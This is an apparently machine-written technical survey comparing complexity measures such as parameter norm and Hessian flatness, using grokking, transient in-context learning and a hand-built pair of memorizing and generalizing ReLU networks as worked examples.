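# Complexity measures compared: how norm, flatness, effective parameters, the local learning coefficient and description length rank memorizing and generalizing networks

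## What it means to trade fit against complexity

A complexity measure assigns a number to a trained neural network, meant to express how elaborate the network's way of computing its outputs is. Such measures are useful because a large network can usually fit its training data in several ways. It can store the examples one by one, which does not help with inputs outside the training set, or it can implement a rule that also covers new inputs. Both can reach perfect accuracy on the training data, so accuracy alone does not explain why a training run ends with one and not the other. Some explanations therefore also consider complexity. They propose that training favours the solution with the best balance of fit and complexity, and that a shift in this balance makes the network switch from one solution to another.

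How much an account that trades fit against complexity predicts depends on how it measures complexity. At least five measures are in use: the overall size of the parameters, the flatness of the loss around the solution, the number of parameters that the data determine, the local learning coefficient (which describes how fast the set of good parameter settings shrinks as the required fit gets better), and the number of bits needed to write the solution down. These measures may rank the complexity of two networks differently, and the predictions can then differ too.

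### Loss, curvature, prior and posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which form a vector θ. The loss measures how far the network's output on an example is from the right answer, and L is the average loss over the n training examples. Two common losses are half the squared error and the negative log likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. With natural logarithms, the negative log likelihood is measured in nats. When it is the loss, n × L is minus the log probability of the whole training set. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly moving θ a small step in the direction in which L falls fastest.

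A solution, or strategy, is a way of computing outputs that a network can learn, together with the parameters that implement it. A memorizing solution fits the training examples or tasks by storing them individually. A generalizing solution fits them with a rule that also holds for examples or tasks outside the training set.

At a minimum of the loss, the slope is zero, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves around that point. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian gives the curvature in one direction. A small change to the parameters raises the loss steeply in a direction with a large eigenvalue and barely changes it in a direction with a zero eigenvalue.

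In Bayesian statistics, a prior φ(θ) spreads probability over the parameter settings before any data are seen. The posterior multiplies φ(θ) by exp(−nL(θ)), the probability of the data under those settings, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one. The posterior weight of a region of parameter space, such as the neighbourhood of one solution, is proportional to the integral of exp(−nL(θ))φ(θ) over that region. The region's free energy is minus the logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines the corresponding free energy for the whole parameter space.

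### The score and the switch

Textbook advice on choosing between two models that fit equally well is to take the simpler one. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, write the advice as a loss function, "error + complexity", and remark that definitions of the complexity term vary even within one class of models. With the amount of data made explicit, the template is

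score = n × average loss + complexity cost,

and the solution with the lower score is the preferred one. The two terms need a common unit. If both are in nats and the score is a free energy, a solution that scores 5 nats lower has posterior odds of about 148 to one in its favour.

Take two solutions. A is simpler, with average loss L(A) and complexity cost K(A). B fits better but costs more. A has the lower score as long as n·L(A) + K(A) < n·L(B) + K(B). Moving the losses to one side and the costs to the other gives the switch condition:

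n × [L(A) − L(B)] = K(B) − K(A).

B is preferred when n, the number of examples, is large enough that n times the loss gap exceeds the complexity gap. If B's loss is 0.01 nats per example lower and its complexity is 50 nats higher, the preference switches to B at 5,000 examples. With a measure that puts the complexity gap at 500 nats, the switch moves to 50,000 examples. With a measure that ranks B as simpler, there is no switch, because B has both lower loss and lower complexity and is preferred at every n.

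The complexity penalty has been constant so far, but it often depends on n. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian result in which the leading part of the penalty is a coefficient times log n. With a coefficient gap of 10 and the same loss gap of 0.01, the preferred solution switches where n / log n = 1,000, at about 9,100 examples. The accumulated loss gap grows faster than log n, so the better-fitting solution is still preferred once n is large enough. That is no longer certain if the penalty grows in proportion to n, as it may for a solution that stores every training example separately. In that case n drops out of the condition, and the outcome depends on whether storing one example adds more to the penalty than it saves in loss. If a network instead stores a fixed list of tasks, the penalty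 for the list stays constant as the training data grows, so the accumulated loss gap eventually exceeds it.

Many authors also apply the template to training, replacing n with the number of training steps. This substitution is natural when every step uses fresh data, but it is still an assumption, because gradient descent is not Bayesian inference. Carroll and colleagues refer to a still unknown principle that would connect the two. When the training set is fixed, n stays the same from one step to the next, so the template does not predict when the balance between fit and complexity will shift during training.

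### Grokking: equal fit, late generalization

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues named it in *Grokking* (2022), where they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. Each number was an abstract symbol to the network, so it had to infer the missing entries from the pattern of the others. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy stayed close to chance until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues saw such delays mainly when the training set was barely large enough for any generalization. With more data, training and held-out accuracy stayed close together.

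The network fits its training set both before and after the change, so the loss gap is roughly zero and the switch condition reduces to K(A) = K(B). The less complex solution is preferred, and the amount of data matters only through its effect on complexity. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) bases its account on this effect. Adding examples from the same rule leaves a generalizing solution's complexity unchanged because it already handles them, while nearly every added example makes a memorizing solution more complex. With very few examples, the memorizing solution is presumably the less complex one, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally complex.

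The generalizing solution's lower complexity does not by itself explain delayed generalization. Varma and colleagues' explanation also requires the network to learn that solution more slowly. When they gave both solutions the same learning speed in a small simulation, test loss fell along with training loss. Carroll and colleagues point out that, in the trade-off they use, more data can only shift the preference from simple to complex solutions, whereas grokking goes from complex to simple at equal loss. Describing grokking in the same Bayesian framework requires the smaller terms of the free energy that the leading-order formula drops.

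### Transient generalization: a better fit that comes late

In transient generalization, the reverse sequence, a generalizing solution appears early in training and later gives way to a memorizing one. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed this with sequences of eight labelled images followed by a ninth that the network had to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, and every class kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore look up a matching image in the sequence, which is in-context learning, or recall the label from its parameters. Tests on sequences with randomly reassigned labels distinguished the two strategies, because only looking up helps on those sequences. In-context learning emerged, peaked and then faded over tens of millions of steps, while the training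 loss kept falling. Earlier experiments in an identical setting had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the strategy had looked permanent.

The template handles this case most easily if the memorizing solution fits better, as it does in the linear regression setting of Carroll and colleagues. Each sequence there comes from one of a fixed number of regression tasks (the task diversity D), and the best predictor for the training distribution uses the list of tasks. A general method that treats every sequence as a new task has somewhat higher loss. The difference shrinks as D grows, because a long list drawn at random resembles the distribution it came from. Since the switch condition multiplies this loss gap by n, a smaller gap delays the switch, and having a longer list to store delays it further. With few tasks, the memorizing solution may even be simpler, in which case there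 is no generalizing phase.

The image experiments fit this account less well. Looking up the matching example was enough to solve their training task completely, yet in-context learning still faded. Any difference in loss must therefore have come from confidence in answers that were already right. Singh and colleagues found that penalizing the squared size of the parameters made in-context learning last longer, up to a point, as one would expect if the memorizing solution has the larger parameter norm. The assumption of two separate solutions is also only approximate. The later paper *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that the strategy remaining at the end was a hybrid of recall and in-context learning.

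### Three meanings of complexity cost

The complexity term in the template can stand for at least three things. More data affects them differently, and authors often switch between them without saying so.

The complexity penalty can come from a prior, as minus the logarithm of the probability that a solution had before any data. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) fit a model of in-context learners in which a strategy's prior probability falls with its compressed length. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the parameters, can also be interpreted as a prior. Varma and colleagues use a form that adds (α/2)‖θ‖² to the average loss, where ‖θ‖, the parameter norm, is the square root of the sum of squared parameters. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s² adds ‖θ‖²/(2s²) to the score. For a dataset of n examples,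 the two agree if α = 1/(n·s²), so the same α corresponds to a different prior at each dataset size. Holding α fixed while adding data in effect tightens the prior, so the penalty in the score, nα‖θ‖²/2, grows as fast as the loss term, whereas the penalty from a fixed prior stays constant and matters less as data accumulate.

Complexity can also mean lost posterior volume. Two solutions may have the same loss and the same prior density at their centres and still differ in how precisely their parameters have to be set. One dimension is enough to see it. Let the loss near a solution be L₀ + ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum and h the curvature, and let the prior density there be φ₀. The integral of exp(−nL)·φ is then φ₀·exp(−nL₀)·√(2π/(nh)), and the free energy comes to

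n·L₀ − log φ₀ + ½ log(nh/2π).

The trade-off has three terms, for misfit, the prior and volume. Quadrupling the curvature in one direction adds log 2, about 0.69 nats, to the volume term. This term also grows with the number of data points n, by ½ log n for each direction with positive curvature, because the posterior narrows as n grows. Directions with zero curvature add no such term in this approximation, and trained networks have many of them, so a plain count of parameters can mislead. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes volume in terms from physics, with training loss as energy and the size of the solution set as entropy. It also notes that an analysis of entropy does not directly describe the dynamics of training.

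The remaining meaning is a pressure from the optimizer. Gradient descent with step size η multiplies a small displacement from the minimum, in a direction of curvature h, by 1 − ηh at each step. If h is larger than 2/η, the displacement grows and the parameters leave the minimum, however well it fits and whatever the prior. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (Harwani, 2026) uses this stability test to compare solutions. The volume cost depends on the same curvature h, but the stability test only excludes minima where h exceeds 2/η. This cutoff cannot be expressed as a number of nats in a sum.

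The evidence on which of these is at work in grokking is mixed. In the experiments of Power and colleagues, weight decay more than halved the data needed for generalization compared with most other interventions. Decay towards the network's random initialization also helped, but less. A preference for small parameters would explain a benefit from decay towards zero but not towards an arbitrary point, so Power and colleagues concluded that this preference explains only part of the effect. Their million-step run had no weight decay, so if a complexity penalty caused the grokking there, it was implicit in the optimizer. Miller and colleagues obtained grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a family of non-neural models, and the grokking disappeared when they removed the complexity term.

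*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) finds the opposite in a model simple enough to solve. The model receives one weak feature that determines the label and many random features that do not. The weights on the random features settle quickly and can fit most of the training labels, while the weight on the useful feature grows at a rate proportional to its strength ε. The model therefore generalizes after a time of order 1/ε without weight decay. With ε = 0.01, 400 examples and 360 random features, a weight decay of 0.001 kept the model from reaching the target of 95% test accuracy. At least in this model, the length of the delay depends on the two speeds of learning and can't be inferred from the difference in complexity between the finished solutions. Other work also leaves the link between complexity scores and the course of training as a conjecture.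 *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) derives a sharp transition from a free-energy-like objective in a simplified model, but calls the extension to transformers a hypothesis, not a proof about gradient descent.

### The worked pair

Harwani's paper contains two networks on which one can compute all the measures exactly, which makes the measures easier to compare. The inputs are strings of d signs, x ∈ {−1,+1}^d, and the target is the product of the first two, y = x₁·x₂. The other d − 2 coordinates are irrelevant. Both networks have a single hidden layer of neurons. Neuron j computes w_j·x + b_j and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (the ReLU function). The network sums these outputs with weights a_j. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over the training set.

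The memorizing network has one neuron for each training example x_i, with input weights r·x_i, bias −r(d − 1) and output weight y_i/r, for some scale r > 0. On x_i, the weighted sum plus bias is rd − r(d − 1) = r, so the neuron contributes r·y_i/r = y_i to the network's output. Changing at least one sign in the input lowers x_i·x from d to at most d − 2, so the sum is at most −r and the neuron outputs 0. Each neuron responds to only one of the 2^d possible inputs, so the network fits the training set perfectly and outputs 0 on every other input.

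The generalizing network uses only the first C coordinates, where C is at least 2. It has one neuron for each of the 2^C sign patterns z that these coordinates can form. The neuron's input weights are r·z on those coordinates and zero elsewhere, its bias is −r(C − 1) and its output weight is z₁·z₂/r. By the same arithmetic, only the neuron whose pattern matches the input fires, so the output is x₁·x₂ on the whole space and the network generalizes perfectly for every C. At C = 2 the network uses only the two coordinates that the rule requires. Larger values of C split the same rule over more neurons, and at C = d the network is a complete lookup table, with one neuron for every possible input, each of the same form as in the memorizing network.

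The scale r multiplies a neuron's input weights and bias and divides its output weight. The two effects cancel, so changing r leaves the function unchanged. A measure that varies with r therefore depends on how the parameters express the function.

The base case is d = 20, n = 1,000, r = 1 and C = 2. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs, and the training set covers just under 0.1% of them. Harwani's memorizing network has 1,000 neurons and the generalizing network has 4, so any comparison would partly reflect their sizes. Adding 996 silent neurons to the generalizing network removes this difference. A silent neuron has zero input weights, zero output weight and a negative bias small enough to ignore in any sum of squares. It doesn't fire on any input, even if its parameters shift very slightly. Each network then has 1,000 neurons with 22 parameters each, for a total of 22,000 parameters.

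| Base case | Memorizing network | Generalizing network |
|---|---|---|
| Working neurons | 1,000, one per training example | 4, one per sign pattern of x₁ and x₂ |
| Silent neurons | 0 | 996 |
| Input weights of a working neuron | ±1 on all 20 coordinates | ±1 on x₁ and x₂, 0 on the other 18 |
| Bias of a working neuron | −19 | −1 |
| Output weight of a working neuron | ±1 | ±1 |
| Training examples per working neuron | 1 | about 250 in a balanced sample |
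| Output on an unseen input | 0 | x₁·x₂ |

These networks are built by hand, so their existence does not show that gradient descent would find either one. Both have zero training loss, so the complexity gap alone decides which scores lower, and in this respect they model grokking. Flipping the labels of 10 of the 1,000 training examples creates a loss gap. The memorizing network can fit the wrong labels by changing the sign of one output weight for each. The generalizing network misses each of the 10 by 2 units, at a loss of 2 per miss, so its average loss rises to 0.02 and n times the loss gap is 20. If half the squared error is measured in nats, as for Gaussian noise of variance one, the memorizing network has the lower score only under a measure that puts its extra complexity below 20 nats.

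## Parameter norm

The parameter norm ‖θ‖ is the length of the parameter vector, or the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Many papers call it the weight norm or the ℓ2 norm. Computing it requires no data or derivatives. It is the only one of the five measures that standard training penalizes directly, through weight decay.

### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

The term (α/2)‖θ‖² that weight decay adds to the average loss has the gradient αθ, so a gradient descent step of size η becomes

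θ ← (1 − ηα)θ − η∇L(θ).

Each step multiplies every parameter by a number slightly below one and then moves it in the direction that lowers the loss. A parameter that has no effect on the loss halves in about 0.69/(ηα) steps, or roughly 690 steps for η = 0.001 and α = 1.

A Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s² leads to the same penalty, because its density at θ is proportional to exp(−‖θ‖²/(2s²)). The constant of proportionality cancels when we compare two networks of equal size. When the penalty strength α is 1/(n·s²), minimizing the penalized loss gives the parameter setting with the highest posterior density. The penalty depends on the prior density at a single point and doesn't account for the volume of good settings around it.

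In practice, this correspondence is often looser. Most grokking experiments use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's gradient by its recent size but applies weight decay separately, so training need not end at the minimum of the penalized loss. Some experiments, including those in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), also exempt the biases from decay, which in Bayesian terms gives them a flat prior.

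### The norms of the worked pair

In the base case, the squared input weights, bias and output weight of a memorizing neuron add up to 20 + 361 + 1 = 382, so 1,000 of them give ‖θ‖² = 382,000. A generalizing neuron contributes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so four give ‖θ‖² = 16, and the silent neurons add practically nothing. Under a Gaussian prior with s = 1, the penalties are 191,000 nats and 8 nats. Most of the memorizing network's squared norm comes from its large biases. If weight decay exempts biases, the squared norms it penalizes fall to 21,000 and 12.

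These values depend on the scale r. For d = 20 and C = 2, Harwani's general formulas give n(381r² + 1/r²) for the memorizing network and 4(3r² + 1/r²) for the generalizing one.

| Scale r | ‖θ‖², memorizing | ‖θ‖², generalizing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 103,810 | 400 | 103,410 |
| 1 | 382,000 | 16 | 381,984 |
| 10 | 38,100,010 | 1,200 | 38,098,810 |
| Each network at its own best r | about 39,000 | about 14 | about 39,000 |

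The difference varies by a factor of almost 1,000, although each network computes the same function in every row. If the two networks have different scales, the ranking can also change. A generalizing network with r = 60 has ‖θ‖² = 43,200, which is more than the memorizing network has at its best scale.

Weight decay determines r. Changing r does not change the loss, so only the penalty affects it, moving r to the value at which the squared output weight equals the sum of the squared input weights and squared bias. This value is r ≈ 0.23 for the memorizing network and r ≈ 0.76 for the generalizing one. The last row of the table is therefore the relevant comparison for a run with weight decay on all parameters. Without weight decay, the norm partly reflects the scale of the initial weights.

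The gap is so large that the ten flipped labels hardly affect the comparison. Fitting them gives the memorizing network an advantage of 20 nats. At r = 1, its extra penalty under the prior falls below 20 nats only if the prior's standard deviation s exceeds about 98. With each network at its best scale, s must still exceed about 31.

### Circuit efficiency

In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed an explanation of grokking based on the parameter norm. Competing accounts at the time included slow representation learning, large initial parameters and sudden spikes in the loss. Varma and colleagues define a circuit as an internal mechanism that maps inputs to outputs, and assume that a network can contain a memorizing and a generalizing circuit at once.

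In a classification task, the network outputs a score, or logit, for each class, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative log likelihood of the right class. This loss keeps falling as the right class's logit grows relative to the others, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the logits, usually by enlarging the parameters, while weight decay shrinks the parameters. These two effects balance at a minimum of the penalized loss.

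Suppose both circuits classify the whole training set correctly. Their logits add up, so either one can increase the network's confidence in the correct labels, which lowers the loss. The more efficient circuit produces larger logits from the same parameter norm. Shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one can therefore keep the logits as large while lowering the norm penalty. If the network learns the memorizing circuit first and the generalizing circuit is more efficient, training keeps shifting norm to the generalizing circuit after training accuracy reaches 100%, and test accuracy rises late.

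Varma and colleagues explain why the generalizing circuit should be the efficient one by considering what happens when the training set grows by one example. The network trained on the larger set can't be more efficient than the one trained on the smaller set. If it were, it would also have a lower penalized loss on the smaller set, and training there should have found it. On average, then, efficiency stays the same or falls as data are added. It stays the same if the network already predicts the new example, and falls if the network needs a larger norm to fit it. Added data therefore make only the memorizing circuit less efficient.

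The worked pair shows this directly, although its loss is squared error and its outputs are fixed at ±1. Each new example adds a neuron to the memorizing network and raises its ‖θ‖² by 382 at r = 1, or by about 39 at its best scale, but doesn't change the generalizing network.

Weight decay favours the generalizing circuit above the critical dataset size, D_crit, where grokking can occur, and favours memorization below it. The worked pair with C = 2 has no critical size at r = 1, because storing even one example requires a larger parameter norm than the whole rule.

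The account also predicts that D_crit, the dataset size at which the preference reverses, doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, α. When both solutions fit equally well, the switch condition is K(A) = K(B), and the factor α/2 cancels from both sides. A stronger penalty should therefore speed up the change without moving D_crit. If one solution has lower loss, α stays in the condition and changes D_crit.

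### Tests of the account

Varma and colleagues measured the two efficiencies separately by training one-layer transformers with AdamW on addition modulo 113. They used random labels, which leave no rule to learn, to get networks that only memorize. To get networks that only generalize, they trained on large datasets and kept those in which more than 95% of the logits' size came from the trigonometric components of the known modular addition algorithm. They then varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random initialization. To produce logits of a given size, memorizing networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while generalizing networks needed the same norm at every dataset size.

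This is the most direct evidence that norm separates the two kinds of solution. However, the norms varied considerably between initializations, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. The test also assumes that memorizing random labels requires as large a norm as memorizing real ones.

Varma and colleagues used the critical dataset size to predict a new effect, which they named ungrokking. A network that has already generalized should go back to memorizing if it continues training on fewer than D_crit examples. They trained networks on all the data until test accuracy was perfect, then continued on subsets of different sizes. Final test accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero within a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided, as expected from the cancellation of α. The same pattern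 appeared on other tasks. Training on new data often makes networks forget old skills, but that can't explain the drop here because the subsets contained no new examples.

Close to D_crit, the circuits are about equally efficient. Varma and colleagues show in a simplified model that the outcome there can be either one circuit or a mixture, depending on how logits grow with the parameters. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's parameters by c multiplies its logits by c^κ. Logits of size w then need a squared norm proportional to w^(2/κ). If κ is below 2, the squared norm grows faster than w, so two circuits with separate parameters can produce the same logits with a smaller total squared norm than one circuit alone. If κ is 2 or more, using only the more efficient circuit gives the smallest squared norm. The worked pair has κ = 2, since scaling a neuron's input weights, bias and output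 weight by c scales its output by c². The outcome should therefore switch abruptly from one circuit to the other.

A mixture would show up as semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues looked for it in 200 runs, with ten initializations at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, out of 12,769 possible pairs. At least six runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, one of them at 83% test accuracy. Other runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs, or passed through several plateaus, before generalizing fully. Six clear cases in 200 runs are weak support for the theory, which did not strictly require semi-grokking. The ungrokking experiments are much stronger evidence.

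Varma and colleagues considered their explanation's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation, because others had already observed grokking without it. They speculated that gradient descent has an implicit bias with a similar effect, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. Later experiments have mostly tested how far the explanation extends beyond weight decay.

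### Generalization while the norm rises

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, generalized the squared-norm penalty to a penalty h(θ) of strength β. They proved that, for small enough β and step size η, and under a condition on the loss near initialization, training has two phases. In the first, the parameters stay close to where they started and the loss becomes very small. In the second, the penalty moves the parameters towards solutions with low h, in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ). If those solutions are the ones that generalize, the result is grokking.

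One experiment on addition modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs used for training, compared penalties on the usual squared norm, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters (the ℓ1 norm) and the sum of each matrix's singular values (the nuclear norm). Penalizing the nuclear norm favours matrices of low rank. All three penalties produced grokking, and the delay was longer when ηβ was smaller. With the ℓ1 penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose while the network generalized.

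In another of their settings, the task is to recover a vector with few nonzero entries from a limited number of measurements, and a squared-norm penalty is lower for a wrong vector than for the true one. For example, if the true vector is (0, 1) and the only measurement is a₁ + 2a₂ = 2, the vector (0.4, 0.8) also fits. Its squared norm is 0.8, against 1 for the true vector, so weight decay favors the wrong vector. The sum of absolute values is 1.2 for the wrong vector and 1 for the true one, so an ℓ1 penalty favors the true one. Notsawo and colleagues found that weight decay alone still caused an abrupt change in test error in this kind of problem, but the change did not bring generalization.

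The optimizer also matters. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) built WanD, an experimental optimizer with no norm penalty that adds random motion and steers training away from loss levels it has already visited often. On addition modulo 67, a one-layer transformer trained with WanD generalized after about 2,000 steps with almost no delay, while its norm kept rising to about 175. Under AdamW, fixing the norm at 30 largely eliminated grokking. A low norm is therefore unnecessary for generalization on this task. This evidence is narrow because Zhang and colleagues tested WanD only on arithmetic, and they describe it as sensitive to its settings and unstable near generalization.

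They propose entropy, the logarithm of the volume of solutions, as a better guide to efficiency than the norm. A solution that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so it occupies more volume. This would also be consistent with the work of Kumar and colleagues, whom they cite, who found generalizing solutions with larger norms than memorizing ones.

The norm can also rise with ordinary optimizers. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, trained a student network on addition and subtraction modulo 107 with 20% of the pairs. The student did not generalize within 30,000 iterations when it learned from the labels alone, with or without weight decay. It generalized quickly when it also learned from the output probabilities of a teacher network that had grokked the same operations modulo 113. This worked without weight decay, and the student's norm rose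 throughout.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi describe this as grokking below the critical data size, but their critical size may not be the same as the D_crit of Varma and colleagues. They define it by whether a run generalizes at all. 20% of the pairs modulo 107 is about 2,290 examples, more than in any of the semi-grokking runs, and some of those needed millions of epochs. The runs without a teacher might therefore have generalized with more training. The teacher's probabilities also contain information that the labels lack, which changes the misfit term as well as the complexity term.

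*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network trained without weight decay, whose norm rose continuously. The network grokked but later lost its ability to generalize. In an otherwise identical experiment with a weight decay of 0.01, the network reached a stable plateau. Weight decay was not needed to find the generalizing solution here, but it seems to have helped the network keep it.

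These experiments refute the claim that a network must reach a low norm to generalize, but not the weaker claim that generalizing circuits are more efficient. Efficiency is the ratio of logits to norm, and without weight decay the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing both. Testing the weaker claim would require comparing memorizing and generalizing solutions at equal logits, as Varma and colleagues did.

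### What the norm does under weight decay

With weight decay, the norm falls between memorization and generalization, as expected. Kataria (2026, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*) trained networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division in 384 configurations, all with AdamW and weight decay between 0.1 and 3. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Kataria tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a substantial delay between memorization and generalization. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The median ratio of the later norm to the earlier one was 0.42, with an interquartile range of 0.31 to 0.54.

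The pattern is consistent, but it can't show that the falling norm caused generalization. Weight decay shrinks any surplus norm once the training set is fitted, whatever else happens in the network, and the sweep has no runs without weight decay for comparison. The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize (rank correlation 0.06), although networks whose norm fell faster tended to generalize earlier.

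Kataria also conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1.0, generalization is suppressed however long training lasts. The data fit at least as well with the explanation that lower weight decay only delays generalization. Somewhat under 60% of the runs at a weight decay of 0.1 generalized, and the rest reached the step limit first. In the fitted trend, generalization takes about 4.4 times as long when weight decay is ten times smaller, a weaker dependence than the inverse proportion that Notsawo and colleagues derived for plain gradient descent.

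Other experiments found that networks generalize at a characteristic norm. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), five models of width 512 had similar average parameter sizes at the transition, with a spread of 14.5%, even where their delays differed greatly. Truong and colleagues found a narrower range on modular addition. With modulus 59 and fixed weight decay, networks trained on 30% to 65% of the data generalized at norms between 54.8 and 56.4. But stronger weight decay lowered this norm, from about 63 at a strength of 0.3 to about 49 at a strength of 3.

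To find out whether networks need to reach this norm, Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm fixed throughout training. The networks generalized at every norm tested near the characteristic value, above and below it. Holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubled the time to generalize. A single rescaling midway through training had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. The characteristic norm is therefore the norm that weight decay has produced by the time the network generalizes, but the network can generalize without reaching it.

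Circuit efficiency is compatible with this result. At a fixed total norm, the circuit that produces larger logits achieves lower loss, so training can still lower the loss by moving norm to the generalizing circuit, without reducing the total.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) attributes grokking to the effective learning rate, the size of the updates relative to the size of the parameters, which could explain why a larger norm slows grokking. Shrinking the parameters raises this rate, and so does a larger step size. In the paper's experiments, targeted increases in the effective learning rate induced grokking at chosen points in training. On this view, weight decay helps partly by making each update relatively larger, which affects the speed of learning and shouldn't be counted in a measure of complexity. Truong and colleagues varied the held norm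 at a fixed learning rate, but a larger norm still makes the same update relatively smaller, so their experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the norm itself from that of the effective learning rate.

### Where the norm is the right cost

A defender of the norm can answer the counterexamples by restricting the claim to training that penalizes the norm. The penalty term in the objective is then (α/2)‖θ‖² under weight decay, or β times the sum of absolute values under an ℓ1 penalty, and Notsawo and colleagues' result gives the expected behavior in either case. Citing the WanD result, Harwani similarly limits the causal claim to full-batch training with AdamW and a closely related method. In Harwani's modular arithmetic experiments, 99% of the runs with weight decay generalized, and none of the 20 runs without any regularization did.

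The restricted claim is well supported, but it explains less because it identifies nothing that penalizes complexity in a run without an explicit penalty, such as the million-step run of Power and colleagues. The implicit preference that Varma and colleagues suggested could fill this gap. Kataria cites a proof that, for networks whose outputs scale as a power of their parameters, gradient descent converges to solutions with a maximal margin. The margin is how far the correct class scores above the next-highest class, relative to the parameter norm, which is close to what efficiency measures. However, the proof concerns very long training and does not cover an optimizer like WanD.

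The claim also depends on architecture. Many transformers contain LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size and so cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it. Much of the total norm then has as little to do with the function as r has in the worked pair. Truong and colleagues found that, in networks with LayerNorm, only the norm of the final output matrix stayed close to a characteristic value at generalization. The norm also can't replace the other complexity measures, since in some runs it and the local learning coefficient move in opposite directions.

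Both penalties rank the worked pair of networks the same way, so we can't use the pair to decide which penalty is right. At r = 1, the sum of absolute values is 40,000 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one.

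## Flatness of the loss

Unlike the parameter norm, flatness depends on the training loss around a solution. A minimum is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Researchers have associated flat minima with good generalization since the 1990s, and some now consider flatness necessary for it. But they define flatness in several ways, and the definitions disagree on the worked pair. The two networks are equally flat under one definition, the memorizing network is flatter under another, and the generalizing network is flatter under a third.

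### Trace and largest eigenvalue

Most definitions reduce the Hessian H to a single number. The trace, Tr H, is the sum of H's eigenvalues, which equals the sum of its diagonal entries. The largest eigenvalue, h_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction. A lower value of either means a flatter minimum.

The trace of the Hessian measures the loss's average sensitivity to parameter changes. Adding independent noise of variance s² to every parameter raises the loss by about ½s²·Tr H on average. The worst case depends on the largest eigenvalue, because moving the parameters a distance ε in the steepest direction raises the loss by about ½h_max·ε². Some studies plot the trace beside the local learning coefficient during training.

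### From flat minima to generalization

*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) gives the classic argument for preferring flat solutions. It defines a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space in which the error stays nearly constant. Parameters in such a region can be rounded coarsely with little effect on the error, and coarse values take fewer bits to write down. One can encode a parameter by repeatedly halving an interval known to contain it, until the remaining piece fits inside the range over which the error stays nearly constant. Each halving takes one bit, so doubling that range saves one bit.

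The last step uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the shortest description of the data. A network that takes fewer bits to describe counts as simpler, and a simple network that fits the data should generalize. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also give a Bayesian version, in which a wide region holds more of the posterior, an effect that corresponds to the volume term of the free energy.

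Two of these steps need extra assumptions. Tolerated ranges translate into bits only if the starting interval is fixed in advance, which amounts to choosing a prior. Short descriptions favour generalization only if the rules behind the data tend to be short in the chosen code.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested an algorithm that searches for flat minima, using the sensitivity of the network's outputs to its weights. One task had 200 noisy training examples, and the noise made a test error of at least 9.27% unavoidable. Ten conventionally trained networks exceeded this error by 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points, while ten trained with the new algorithm exceeded it by up to 0.25. The algorithm left a single useful hidden unit with an input weight of magnitude about 30, so the flat solution still included a large weight.

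### The curvature of the worked pair

Both networks in the worked pair have zero training error, which simplifies the Hessian of half the squared error to

H = (1/n) Σ g_i g_iᵀ,

where g_i is the gradient of the network's output on training example x_i. Exactly one neuron fires on each example, and it contributes a·(w·x_i + b) to the output. The derivative with respect to its output weight a is r. The derivatives with respect to its d input weights and its bias are all ±1/r. The squared length of g_i is therefore r² + (d+1)/r² for every example, and the trace is the average of these lengths:

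Tr H = r² + (d+1)/r².

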